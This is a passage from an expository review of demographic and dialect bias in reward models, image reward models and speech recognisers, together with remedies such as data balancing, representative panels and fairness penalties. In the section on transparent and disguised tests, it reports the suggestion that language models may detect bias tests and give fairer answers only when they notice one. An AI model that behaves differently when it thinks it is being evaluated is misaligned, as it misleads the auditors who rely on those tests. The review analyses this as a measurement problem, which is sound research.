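Unusual form alone can make a reward model less accurate. *reWordBench* (2025) reports that leading reward models lost much of their accuracy after small changes that preserved the meaning of a text or the ranking of the responses, and that some fell well below chance. The drop in accuracy on translated AAL might therefore come more from odd spelling than from dialect.

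By contrast, *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) found that AAL reduced language models' accuracy more than random character changes did. Yang gave the models reasoning problems in standard English, in AAL, in other languages and with random character changes. Accuracy fell by 3.09 points with AAL and by 0.04 to 1.23 points with the other changes. These models were solving problems, and reward models might respond differently.

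The same study tested ten newer reward models, with much less clear results than those of Mire and colleagues. Each model scored the same correct answer twice, once after a problem in standard English and once after the AAL version. The differences were small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25. Scores were higher with standard English for programming problems and higher with AAL for logic and planning. Even these differences may mean little, because the two versions of a problem are different prompts and training does not make scores comparable between prompts.

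Yang also used Christian and colleagues' method, in which reward models score single words and word fragments as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". A simple penalty on dialect words therefore doesn't explain the low scores of translated AAL, although "Calculate" is a strange answer to the question.

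To separate the effect of dialect from that of odd spelling, an auditor could randomly misspell as many words in each original text as the translation changed. If accuracy fell by 4 points with AAL and by 3 with random misspellings, only 1 point would be due to dialect. The auditor could also test the grammar rules without the spelling rules.

### Whether AAL speakers want replies in AAL

Mire and colleagues found that reward models steer conversations towards standard English even when the user writes in AAL. Whether this is a fault depends on what AAL speakers want, and some of them prefer standard English from a chatbot. *Finding A Voice* (2025) describes a chatbot that writes its reply and then translates it into AAL, which separates the effect of dialect from that of content. Mire and colleagues cite its finding that AAL speakers rated the AAL version as less trustworthy and less suited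 to its role than the standard English version.

AAL speakers also preferred the standard English model in *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), while users of queer slang had no strong preference between standard English and their own variety. The paper suggests that people have grown used to standard English in digital technology. They may also dislike a machine's imitation of their dialect more than the same dialect from a person. In either case, a low score for an AAL reply could match many AAL speakers' preferences.

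That defence applies to replies, not to a failure to understand AAL prompts, and only to the people and situations in these studies. Someone who asks for song lyrics or dialogue in AAL presumably wants AAL, and an auditor would need such prompts to test whether the scores change when the user asks for the dialect. In the best comparison, AAL speakers would choose between the two versions of each reply, and the auditor would check how often the reward model gave their choice the higher score.

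### Matched images of different people

Matched tests can also vary the person instead of the dialect. *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) describes a simple text version that adds "I am a woman." or "I am a man." to the start of otherwise identical responses. Real responses rarely begin this way, so the test can show that a reward model is sensitive to such statements, but not how often this matters in practice.

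In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) varied the apparent race and gender of people in images to test image reward models. These models score how good an image is for a given text prompt, and developers use the scores to select or improve the output of image generators. The team tested PickScore, ImageReward and HPS, which are trained on people's preferences between images, and CLIP and VQAScore, which measure how well an image matches a description.

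The tests used three collections of images that show different people in the same pose or setting. HPS and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even when the prompt asked for a "dishonest" or "emotional" person. VQAScore ranked images of White people above those of Black people for flattering descriptions and below them for unflattering ones. Scores for occupations tended to follow employment statistics, so images of men scored higher for jobs that mostly men do, and images of women scored higher for jobs that mostly women do. The only exceptions were a substantial number of mostly female jobs for which images of men still scored higher.

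Equal scores are easier to defend as a standard here than in the dialect tests, because a picture of a Black doctor fits the prompt "a photo of a doctor" as well as a picture of a White one. But Abdel Magid and colleagues acknowledge that the images sometimes also differed in earrings, facial hair and backgrounds.

They also tested using the scores to improve images. An image generator starts from random noise, and software adjusts it step by step to raise the score. The team searched for noise that produced, for instance, a Black woman from a prompt that mentioned only a doctor, and then ran 100 of these adjustment steps. Of the images that did not show a White person at the start, 89% showed one at the end with HPS, 76% with ImageReward and 36% with CLIP. Most images that started with a White person still showed one at the end.

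The reward models seem to have caused much of the change in apparent race. When the team ran the process in reverse, to lower the score, the people in the images mostly kept their apparent race. This makes it less likely that the generator had only drifted back to its usual output, which was possible because the team had to search for the starting noise.

The team used CLIP to classify race, comparing each image with photographs of people who had stated their own race. This is a weakness because CLIP was also one of the audited models, and HPS is CLIP with further training. Changing an image to raise either model's score could change how CLIP classifies it more than it changes what a person would see. Human raters could determine how much of the shift people can see.

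In a separate experiment, the prompts specified the person's gender. After optimisation with PickScore, the share of images that a filter flagged as sexual or explicit rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Comparing only the scores of finished images would not have revealed this.

### When the contrast is visible to the model

Another problem with matched tests is that a model given both versions together may respond differently to an obvious test of bias than to an ordinary task. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) asked 14 language models to divide $10,000 among people who needed money for rent, medical bills or education. The names suggested each person's race and gender.

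In the transparent version, the appeals were identical apart from the names. In the disguised version, each name came with a different story. Lukk rotated the names and stories so that every group had every story equally often across the set. No single prompt looked like a test, but the averages allowed a fair comparison between groups.

| | Transparent | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between White and other claimants | $36 | $121 |
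| Average gap between women and men | $25 | $102 |
| Equal splits when race varied (median model) | 100% | 2% |
| Equal splits when gender varied (median model) | 100% | 28% |

When the names stayed the same and only the cause of the hardship varied, the median model split the money equally in 3% of cases, so the similarity of the appeals alone doesn't explain the equal splits. Lukk suggests that the models may detect that they are being tested, may have learned to handle prompts that look like familiar bias tests, or may be applying a sound principle that people with equal needs should get equal amounts. The third explanation doesn't account for the gaps in the disguised version.

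The disguised gaps are still small, since $121 is about 5% of the average award of $2,500 in the race comparisons. Part of the increase is probably due to chance. Lukk averaged the size of each model's gap regardless of its direction, so random differences add up instead of cancelling out. If awards varied by a standard deviation of $500 for reasons unrelated to race, 120 disguised prompts would produce an average gap of $50 to $60 even without bias. Equal splits don't have this variation. Shuffling the names among the appeals and recalculating the gap would show how much of the $121 is due to chance.

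The type of question also affected the results. Black, Hispanic and Asian claimants scored slightly higher than White ones when the models rated one appeal at a time, but Asian claimants came slightly lower when the models ranked several.

Showing both versions together can increase bias instead of hiding it. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) asked three language models to rate tweets for traits such as intelligence and rudeness. They used the 2,019 tweets and rewrites that make up most of the human-written pairs in the reward model study. The models generally rated AAL tweets worse than their standard English versions, and the gap grew when both were shown together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by about half. Naming the dialects widened the gap further in side-by-side ratings for two of the three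 models.

The two studies may disagree because their tasks differ. When appeals are identical except for the names, the obvious fair answer is to split the money equally. Two tweets in different dialects look different, and asking how articulate they are can lead the model to treat that difference as relevant.

A conventional reward model never receives the two versions together, so it cannot react to the contrast between them. The problem is more serious for AI judges that read both responses at once. An auditor should test such a judge in both formats and report both results. In the disguised format, the judge would read each response pair in only one dialect at a time, mixed with pairs on other subjects, and the auditor would swap the dialects in a later session. Finding no bias in the transparent format alone would be weak evidence that the judge treats the dialects equally in ordinary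 use.

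## What causes the gaps and what narrows them

Koenecke and colleagues suspected that a shortage of recordings of Black speakers caused the gap they had found, but they could not test this on commercial products. Researchers who train their own recognisers can test it by adding such recordings and checking whether the gap narrows. Researchers can also test the cause of a reward model's gap by trying a remedy, as long as the results show whether it reduced learning loss or only moved conflict loss from one group to another.

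### Adding recordings of the worst-served speakers

Some of the evidence that missing recordings contribute to the gaps is only a correlation. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2019) studied French radio and television recordings in *Gender Representation in French Broadcast Corpora and Its Impact on ASR Performance*. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* reports that women were 34% of the speakers and had 23% of the speaking time. It also reports that the recogniser got 42.9% of women's words wrong, compared with 34.3% of men's. But few of the women were presenters, and the recogniser could do well with women used to speaking on air if it had enough recordings of them. Part of the gap may therefore come from professional speaking habits.

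*English Accent Accuracy Analysis in a State-of-the-Art Automatic Speech Recognition System* (2021) reports the fewest errors for accents from the United States, Canada, Ireland, England and New Zealand, and attributes this to their larger share of the training data. But most people in those countries are native speakers, who may be easier to transcribe for other reasons.

*Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023) describes a more direct test. The recogniser started with an error rate of 5.2% for mainstream American English and 6.5% for African American Language (AAL), which is a quarter higher. The researchers then trained it further on recordings of AAL. The error rate for AAL fell to 6.0% while the rate for mainstream English stayed at 5.2%, which reduced the gap from 1.3 points to 0.8. In their first attempt, the error rate for mainstream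 English had risen slightly, to 5.3%. They fixed this by lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each batch of examples changes the model.

More training of any kind might have helped AAL speakers, so a comparison with other recordings is useful. Kim, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition*, made one for Indian accents. They used software to find Indian-accented speech in a large collection, then trained a recogniser further on either that speech or randomly chosen speech. Results with the Indian-accented speech were 10.0% better than with the random speech when the software had learned from labelled accents, and 5.3% better when it had sorted the recordings without labels. The improvement therefore depended on the accent of the added recordings, not only on their number.

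Training a speech recogniser only on one group's recordings can make it less accurate for others. *Cross-Language Transfer Learning, Continuous Learning, and Domain Adaptation* (2020) used interviews from the Corpus of Regional African American Language, the source of the Black speakers' recordings in the 2020 audit. A recogniser trained only on these interviews made many more errors on WSJ, a standard dataset. Further training on the two datasets combined kept most of the accuracy on WSJ and reduced accuracy only a little for speakers of African American Language. We would expect this if the gap is learning loss.

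### Why equal shares did not give equal errors

Two groups with equal shares of the training data should have equal error rates if a shortage of recordings fully explains the gap between them. Garnerin, Rossato and Besacier (2021), in *Investigating the Impact of Gender Representation in ASR Training Data*, tested this with LibriSpeech, a large collection of volunteers' audiobook recordings. They built three training sets of 3,816 books each, with women reading 30%, 50% or 70% of the books, and trained a recogniser on each set. They also trained two recognisers on smaller sets of 2,671 books, one read only by men and the other only by women. The table shows the recognisers' word error rates on 87 other books.

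| Books read by women | Error rate for women | Error rate for men | Women minus men, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.6 |
| 30% | 10.9% | 8.3% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 11.0% | 9.1% | 1.9 |
| 70% | 9.6% | 8.3% | 1.3 |
| 100% | 10.9% | 12.7% | −1.8 |

Leaving women out altogether clearly hurt them. The gap also narrowed as women's share rose from 30% to 70%, but not in the way the simple explanation predicts. Going from 30% to 50% did not reduce women's errors, and the gap shrank only because men's errors increased. Going from 50% to 70% then reduced men's errors, even though the number of books read by men fell from 1,908 to 1,145.

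The choice of individual readers affected error rates at least as much as the share of women did. Garnerin and colleagues made two further balanced training sets with different readers, and the overall error rates were 9.3% and 7.7%, compared with 10.2% for the first balanced set. The three sets with different shares of women ranged only from 9.0% to 10.2%. Retraining on the same balanced set from different random starting values made no significant difference, so the readers were the likely cause. Garnerin and colleagues suggest that a recogniser does well when the voices in its training data happen to resemble those in the test. Such chance resemblance matters more in their study because the test had only 40 speakers.

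In *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology*, ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025) used the same audiobooks but started from a small version of Whisper, which OpenAI had already trained on 680,000 hours of speech. They trained it further on 11 sets of 2,671 recordings, with women's share ranging from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. Before this training, the error rate was 11.7% for women and 9.1% for men. After further training on recordings of men alone, it was 8.5% for women and 8.4% for men.

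The gender gap almost disappeared after extra training that added no recordings of women. The training probably adapted Whisper to audiobooks and to LibriSpeech's transcript style, which for some reason helped women more. Across the 11 sets, the correlation between women's share of the recordings and their error rate was only 0.07.

ElGhazaly and colleagues recommend that women make up 60% to 70% of the recordings as the best compromise between accuracy and fairness. Their results are too erratic to support such a precise figure. Women's error rate was 7.5% when they made up 70% of the recordings and 9.6% when they made up 80%, and there is no obvious reason why the larger share would raise it. The study did one training run per share and tested on 33 speakers, so the choice of readers in each set may explain most of the variation.

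The two experiments are consistent if a group's share of the training data matters most when the model has had little earlier training on that group's speech. A new recogniser trained only on men's speech does badly on women's, whereas Whisper had already been trained on a huge amount of speech. The number of speakers matters separately from the number of hours, since 100 hours of speech could come from five people or 500. *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness* (2025) criticises an earlier study of accents for controlling neither the number of speakers nor how many hours each contributed. Without those controls, an apparent effect of accent could be due to having more voices.

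### Where in a speech model the gap arises

Many recognisers start from a speech model pretrained on recordings without transcripts. Developers then fine-tune it by training it further on transcribed speech. In *Where Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Become Unfair?*, Herron, Hjuler and colleagues (2026) looked for the gap between groups inside seven pretrained models and the part of Whisper that processes sound. These models pass a recording through a series of layers, each transforming the previous layer's output. The researchers kept each model fixed and trained a very simple decoder to turn each layer's output into text. Because the decoder could learn little by itself, they attributed differences between groups mainly to the layer's output.

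For each trait, such as age, they calculated

bias = average over groups of |the group's error rate − the overall error rate|.

If the overall error rate is 22%, and the rates are 20% for native speakers and 30% for non-native speakers, the two groups differ from the overall rate by 2 and 8 points, and the bias is the average of those differences, 5 points.

They found bias from the first layer onwards. Children and non-native speakers fared worst, and the bias grew in later layers as overall accuracy improved. Part of that growth may come from the measure, because the early layers get most words wrong for everybody, which leaves little room for groups to differ. Ginjala and colleagues saw the same effect when they blanked out parts of recordings.

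Fine-tuning on transcribed English from Common Voice, a public collection of volunteers' recordings, lowered the overall error rate but hardly changed the bias. A method meant to improve fairness, which trains the later layers to discard information about who is speaking, did no better. Herron and colleagues conclude that the bias arises in pretraining and is hard to remove by fine-tuning. This is consistent with the success with AAL, where the researchers fine-tuned on recordings of the group that had more errors.

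A model pretrained only on French showed much the same pattern for non-native speakers of English as the models pretrained on English. This is evidence against explaining the pattern only by each group's share of the pretraining data. Herron and colleagues think some groups' speech in these datasets may be inherently harder to model. However, they trained all the decoders on English, so the decoders' training data could still have an effect.

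A gap can also come from a specific fault. Ginjala and colleagues found that Whisper's medium version got 13.2% of words wrong on Indian-accented speech, while the larger version 3 got 19.0% wrong. The larger model substituted wrong words less often (8.3%, compared with 10.0%), but it added words nobody had said at a rate of 9.6%, often by repeating a phrase over and over. With American accents, the rate of added words was about 1%. Adding more Indian-accented recordings might reduce this problem, but so might software that detects and stops repeated phrases.

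Ginjala and colleagues consider the design of the part that processes sound more important for fairness than the size of the language model. Among models of about the same size, one that compressed the sound less had smaller differences between accents. But it had larger differences between ethnic groups, and the models also differ in their training data, so the comparison suggests that the design matters but doesn't isolate its effect.

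### What a reward model inherits from its language model

Reward models also begin with pretraining, because developers build them from language models already trained on vast amounts of text. Christian and colleagues tested how far this pretraining determines the scores. Using a single question, they had found that reward models built on Gemma favour words like "love", while those built on Llama favour words like "freedom". They repeated the test with 54 versions of the prompt and 263 words that psychologists associate with either agency (individual achievement) or communion (relationships with others).

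The difference held across the ten reward models. Those built on Llama ranked agency words higher, and those built on Gemma ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, as expected if the scores reflect values and not just familiarity with certain words. The differences were medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations.

The researchers found the same pattern in the language models themselves, before anyone had trained them on preference comparisons. One of their methods reverses the formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning. Anyone who knows the probabilities before and after training can recover the scores, apart from a constant that is the same for all responses to a prompt:

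score = (1/β) × log(probability after / probability before) + constant.

Christian and colleagues treated Gemma as the model before training and Llama as the model after it, although neither was made from the other. They then calculated the word scores that would have turned Gemma into Llama during training. The ratio between a very rare word's probabilities in the two models can be huge but make no practical difference, so the researchers gave more weight to words that at least one model was likely to use. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of different sizes, and the difference tended to be larger for larger models.

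To see whether people's choices could override this inheritance, the team trained reward models from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the difference between the two narrowed for about the first third of training, then levelled off and never closed. With a second dataset, the team varied the number of comparisons from 13,000 to 106,000. More data weakened the inherited difference, but mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons.

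That figure comes from two small models and one pair of values, so it is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both the others after training on 100,000 comparisons. Two reward models that other researchers trained on more than 630,000 comparisons also kept a large difference, although their training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities. Even so, 100,000 comparisons is more than PRISM contains.

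Gaps in the candidate responses may help inherited values persist. If annotators never see a religious reply, the reward model's scores for such replies can stay close to those implied by the language model it started from.

Inheritance explains differences between reward models, but Christian and colleagues did not measure whether it causes gaps between groups of people, because they compared rankings of words rather than agreement with people's choices. If a group would choose against an inherited value and its choices do not conflict with other people's, the resulting errors are learning loss, which enough varied data should remove. Preference data may also affect the gaps. Li and colleagues audited two reward models that were built from the same Mistral model but trained on different preference data. Their agreement gaps averaged 6.4 and 5.1 points over the nine attributes, a difference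 small enough that it could be chance.

### Following dialect through the stages of training

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang looked for the source of dialect gaps at each stage of a language model's development. The first stage is tokenisation, which splits text into the short pieces, or tokens, that the model processes. Tweets in AAL needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than the same tweets in standard English, perhaps because the software that chooses the tokens learns mostly from standard spelling.

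Tokenisation, the way a model splits text into pieces, could cause the gap in reasoning accuracy between AAL and standard English. Yang tested this by making nine models read their prompts one character at a time. The gap narrowed in four models and widened in five, so how a model splits its prompt is probably not the main cause. But the models had been trained on text split in the usual way, so tokenisation could still have contributed to the gap during training.

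Yang's second test compared how training on each dialect would change a model's parameters. The direction of that change is called the gradient, and Yang measured the similarity between gradients on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.35 for the same reasoning problem in AAL and in standard English, but 0.57 for two unrelated problems in standard English. Yang takes this as evidence that dialect is harder for models to learn from than unrelated content in standard English.

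Other changes to the text had almost the same effect. Deleting 15% of the characters from the standard English version gave a similarity of 0.36, and capitalising letters at random gave 0.34. The measure seems to react strongly to any unusual form, and two unrelated problems from one benchmark may resemble each other in layout and wording. Perplexity is easier to interpret. All nine models had higher perplexity on AAL, about 1.75 times as high as on standard English versions of the same problems. In the speech audit, GPT-2 had predicted Black speakers' words better, but the two groups were saying different things.

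At the reward model stage, whether standard English or AAL scored higher depended on earlier training as well as on the topic. One developer's reward models scored standard English an average of 0.41 points higher than AAL when trained from a base Llama model, but 0.19 points lower when trained from a version that had already learned to follow instructions. These averages, too, compare scores across different prompts.

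Yang concludes that every stage adds to the disadvantage. Yang found differences at every stage but trained no models, and acknowledges that the experiments cannot identify when the disparities enter. A difference in a finished reward model may not have come from preference training. Testing whether it did would require changing one stage, retraining the model and measuring the gap again, as Christian and colleagues did with the base model.

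### Training on a representative panel

If an unrepresentative group of annotators causes the gaps, changing whose preferences count should narrow them. Sana and colleagues tried this with their panel of 145 PRISM participants, using methods from citizens' assemblies, which choose ordinary people by lot. An algorithm set the odds for a lottery among all panels that met their quotas for American adults. It made the lowest chance any person had of being selected as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. This keeps people from being excluded just because their combination of traits is hard to fit into the quotas.

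They used the lottery in two ways. The hard panel is one draw of 145 people, and only their comparisons enter training. The soft panel keeps everyone, but gives each comparison the weight

weight = the annotator's chance of selection / the annotator's number of comparisons.

If someone had a 10% chance of selection and 40 comparisons, each comparison would have a weight of 0.0025. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over many draws, training on a hard panel has the same objective as training on the soft panel.

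The researchers trained versions of Llama directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. They judged the results against 75 principles from the consultation of about 1,000 Americans. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and then ranked the models' answers by how well they followed it. The researchers did not ask panel members or anyone else which answers they preferred.

| Training data | Annotators | Comparisons | Wins against the model trained on all of PRISM |
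|---|---|---|---|
| Hard panel | 145 | 5,737 | 61.8% |
| Soft panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 52.0% |

The soft panel's result is just above 50%, the level that indicates no difference, with a margin of error of about 1.4 points. The hard panel did much better, which is puzzling because the two have the same objective on average. If representativeness caused the improvement, the soft panel should have gained about as much.

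One possible explanation is that the models trained on smaller datasets saw the same data more times. All the models trained for 3,538 steps, which meant two passes through the full dataset but about 20 through the hard panel's data. A subset that PRISM's creators had balanced to represent the United States, with 230 people and 9,541 comparisons, got about 12 passes and came second. The order of the models therefore matches the number of passes as well as it matches representativeness. To test this explanation, Sana and colleagues retrained the models for the two smaller sets for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as those of the other models. The order stayed the same and the differences shrank only modestly, so extra training does not fully explain them.

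Luck could also explain the result, because the hard panel is a single draw and the choice of individual readers made a large difference in the audiobook experiment. None of the five models in the main comparison was trained on data from 145 people chosen at random. Adding one would show how much of the advantage comes from the quotas and how much from using a small set of people.

The panel was also less American than its quotas suggest. Only 56 members came from the American part of PRISM, and 27 came from Britain. A British Christian aged 60 could fill a place intended for an American with the same traits, although the two may want different things from a chatbot.

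Even a perfectly representative panel can only change which group bears conflict loss, not remove it. If a group were barely present in the data, new comparisons from its members could reduce learning loss, but the soft panel only gives more weight to existing comparisons. Sana and colleagues report no agreement rates by group, so their experiment cannot show whether any group's shortfall shrank.

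### Penalising unequal scores

Li and colleagues tried to correct finished reward models instead of the data. Their method, Fair Reward Modeling or FaRM, uses pairs of the answers that language models wrote as members of different groups. It trains the reward model further to minimise

(1 − λ) × average of (score of answer 1 − score of answer 2)² + λ × (change in the model's parameters)².

The first part penalises unequal scores, and the second keeps the model close to the original. The model doesn't change when λ is 1, but when λ is 0 the best solution is to give every response the same score, which makes the scores equal but useless. Li and colleagues tried several values in between.

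| | Gemma 2B, before | Gemma 2B, after | Llama 3B, before | Llama 3B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement gap on PRISM, in points | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Average squared difference in score | 0.53 | 0.08 | 2.67 | 0.45 |
| Benchmark score for chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Benchmark score for safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Benchmark score for reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

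The fall in the squared difference is weak evidence of greater fairness, because dividing all of the Gemma model's scores by 2.6 would have the same effect without changing any rankings. The fall in the agreement gap is more important because rescaling cannot produce it. Li and colleagues write that agreement improved for groups the model had served badly and may have fallen slightly for some others. But in their main results they report only the gap, which can also shrink because the model gets worse for everyone.

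Random errors alone are unlikely to explain how much FaRM narrowed the gap between groups. If a reward model agrees with one group 70% of the time and with another 60%, replacing a fifth of its rankings with coin tosses would lower those rates to 66% and 58%, narrowing the gap from 10 points to 8. Matching FaRM's reduction would require replacing more than 40% of the rankings, which would also have lowered the Gemma model's chat score from 94 to about 76. It fell only to 89. Random errors could still explain part of the improvement, because people in PRISM often chose between similar responses, and small scoring errors would change those rankings more easily than the benchmark's clearer ones.

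The method probably looks better than it is because the researchers chose λ using the test data. They reported the version that scored best on that data, so some of its advantage may be luck that would not recur on new data.

The penalty also treats every difference in score as unfair, so FaRM pushes two answers' scores together even when one is more accurate or better written, whatever its perspective. This might be why the benchmark scores fell.

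Where groups want opposite things, equal scores split the conflict loss between them. In the earlier example with groups A and B, a model with equal scores has to pick at random on the half of the comparisons where the groups disagree, so it matches each group's choices half the time there. Overall agreement with A falls from 80% to 65%, and agreement with B rises from 50% to 65%. The gap disappears, but the average over everyone falls from 71% to 65% because A has more members. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much equality between groups is worth, which agreement rates can't determine. In this example, FaRM would not reduce learning loss, such as errors from misreading B's dialect.

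### Training for the worst-served group

Another approach, group-robust training, focuses on whichever group the model serves worst. It gives more weight to groups with high errors and adjusts the weights during training as those errors change. Kim and colleagues used a version of it, together with two other techniques, to train software that identifies accents. The combination made the software considerably better at recognising accents with few recordings. In principle, group-robust training could reduce loss for small accent groups without disadvantaging large ones.

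MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, applies the idea to chatbots and people who disagree. It sorts annotators into clusters by their choices, so it needs no demographic labels, and trains a separate reward model for each cluster. It then trains one chatbot to maximise

the smallest, over all clusters, of the chatbot's average score from that cluster's reward model.

Scores from different reward models have no natural common scale. If every score in one cluster's model were 100 points higher, the method would rarely count that cluster as the worst off. Developers have to put the scores on a common scale before using the method, and how they do it affects which cluster the chatbot favours.

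Agreement rates avoid that problem and make the cost to other groups easy to calculate. In the example, suppose a model sides with A on a share s of the contested comparisons and with B on the rest. Then

agreement with A = 50% + 30% × s, and agreement with B = 80% − 30% × s.

Ordinary pooled training sets s to 1, which gives agreement rates of 80% and 50%. The lower of the two rates is highest when s is one half, which puts both groups at 65%, as with equal scores. This result doesn't depend on the sizes of the groups. If B were only 5% of the population, setting s to one half would still lower agreement by 15 points for 95% of people and raise it by 15 points for the other 5%, so average agreement would fall from 78.5% to 65%.

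The trade-off can be even more lopsided when a group disagrees internally. Suppose group C, whose members split 55 to 45 on every comparison, replaces B. A reward model can agree with C at most 55% of the time, and pooled training gives 50%. A method that raises the lowest agreement rate would treat C as badly served and side with it on six of every seven contested comparisons. Both groups would end up at about 54%, which is a loss of 26 points for A and a gain of 4 for C.

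It makes more sense to reduce the largest shortfall from a ceiling. A's shortfall is 30% × (1 − s) and C's is 5% × s. These are equal when s is six-sevenths, which gives A about 76% and C about 51%, each about 4 points below its ceiling. Estimating ceilings first can make this kind of training much less wasteful, but most datasets lack the repeated labels needed to estimate them.

None of these methods removes conflict loss as long as everyone gets the same scores. Keeping a separate reward model for each group, and using it only for that group's members, could bring both A and B to 80%, but each model would have less data to learn from. If a developer divided PRISM's 57,750 comparisons equally among five groups, each model would have about 11,500. Christian and colleagues needed about 100,000 to weaken the values their reward models had inherited from the underlying language model, so each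 group might get scores that reflect that language model more than the group's own choices. The developer would also have to find out which group each user belongs to, and people who don't fit their group's average would still get the wrong scores.
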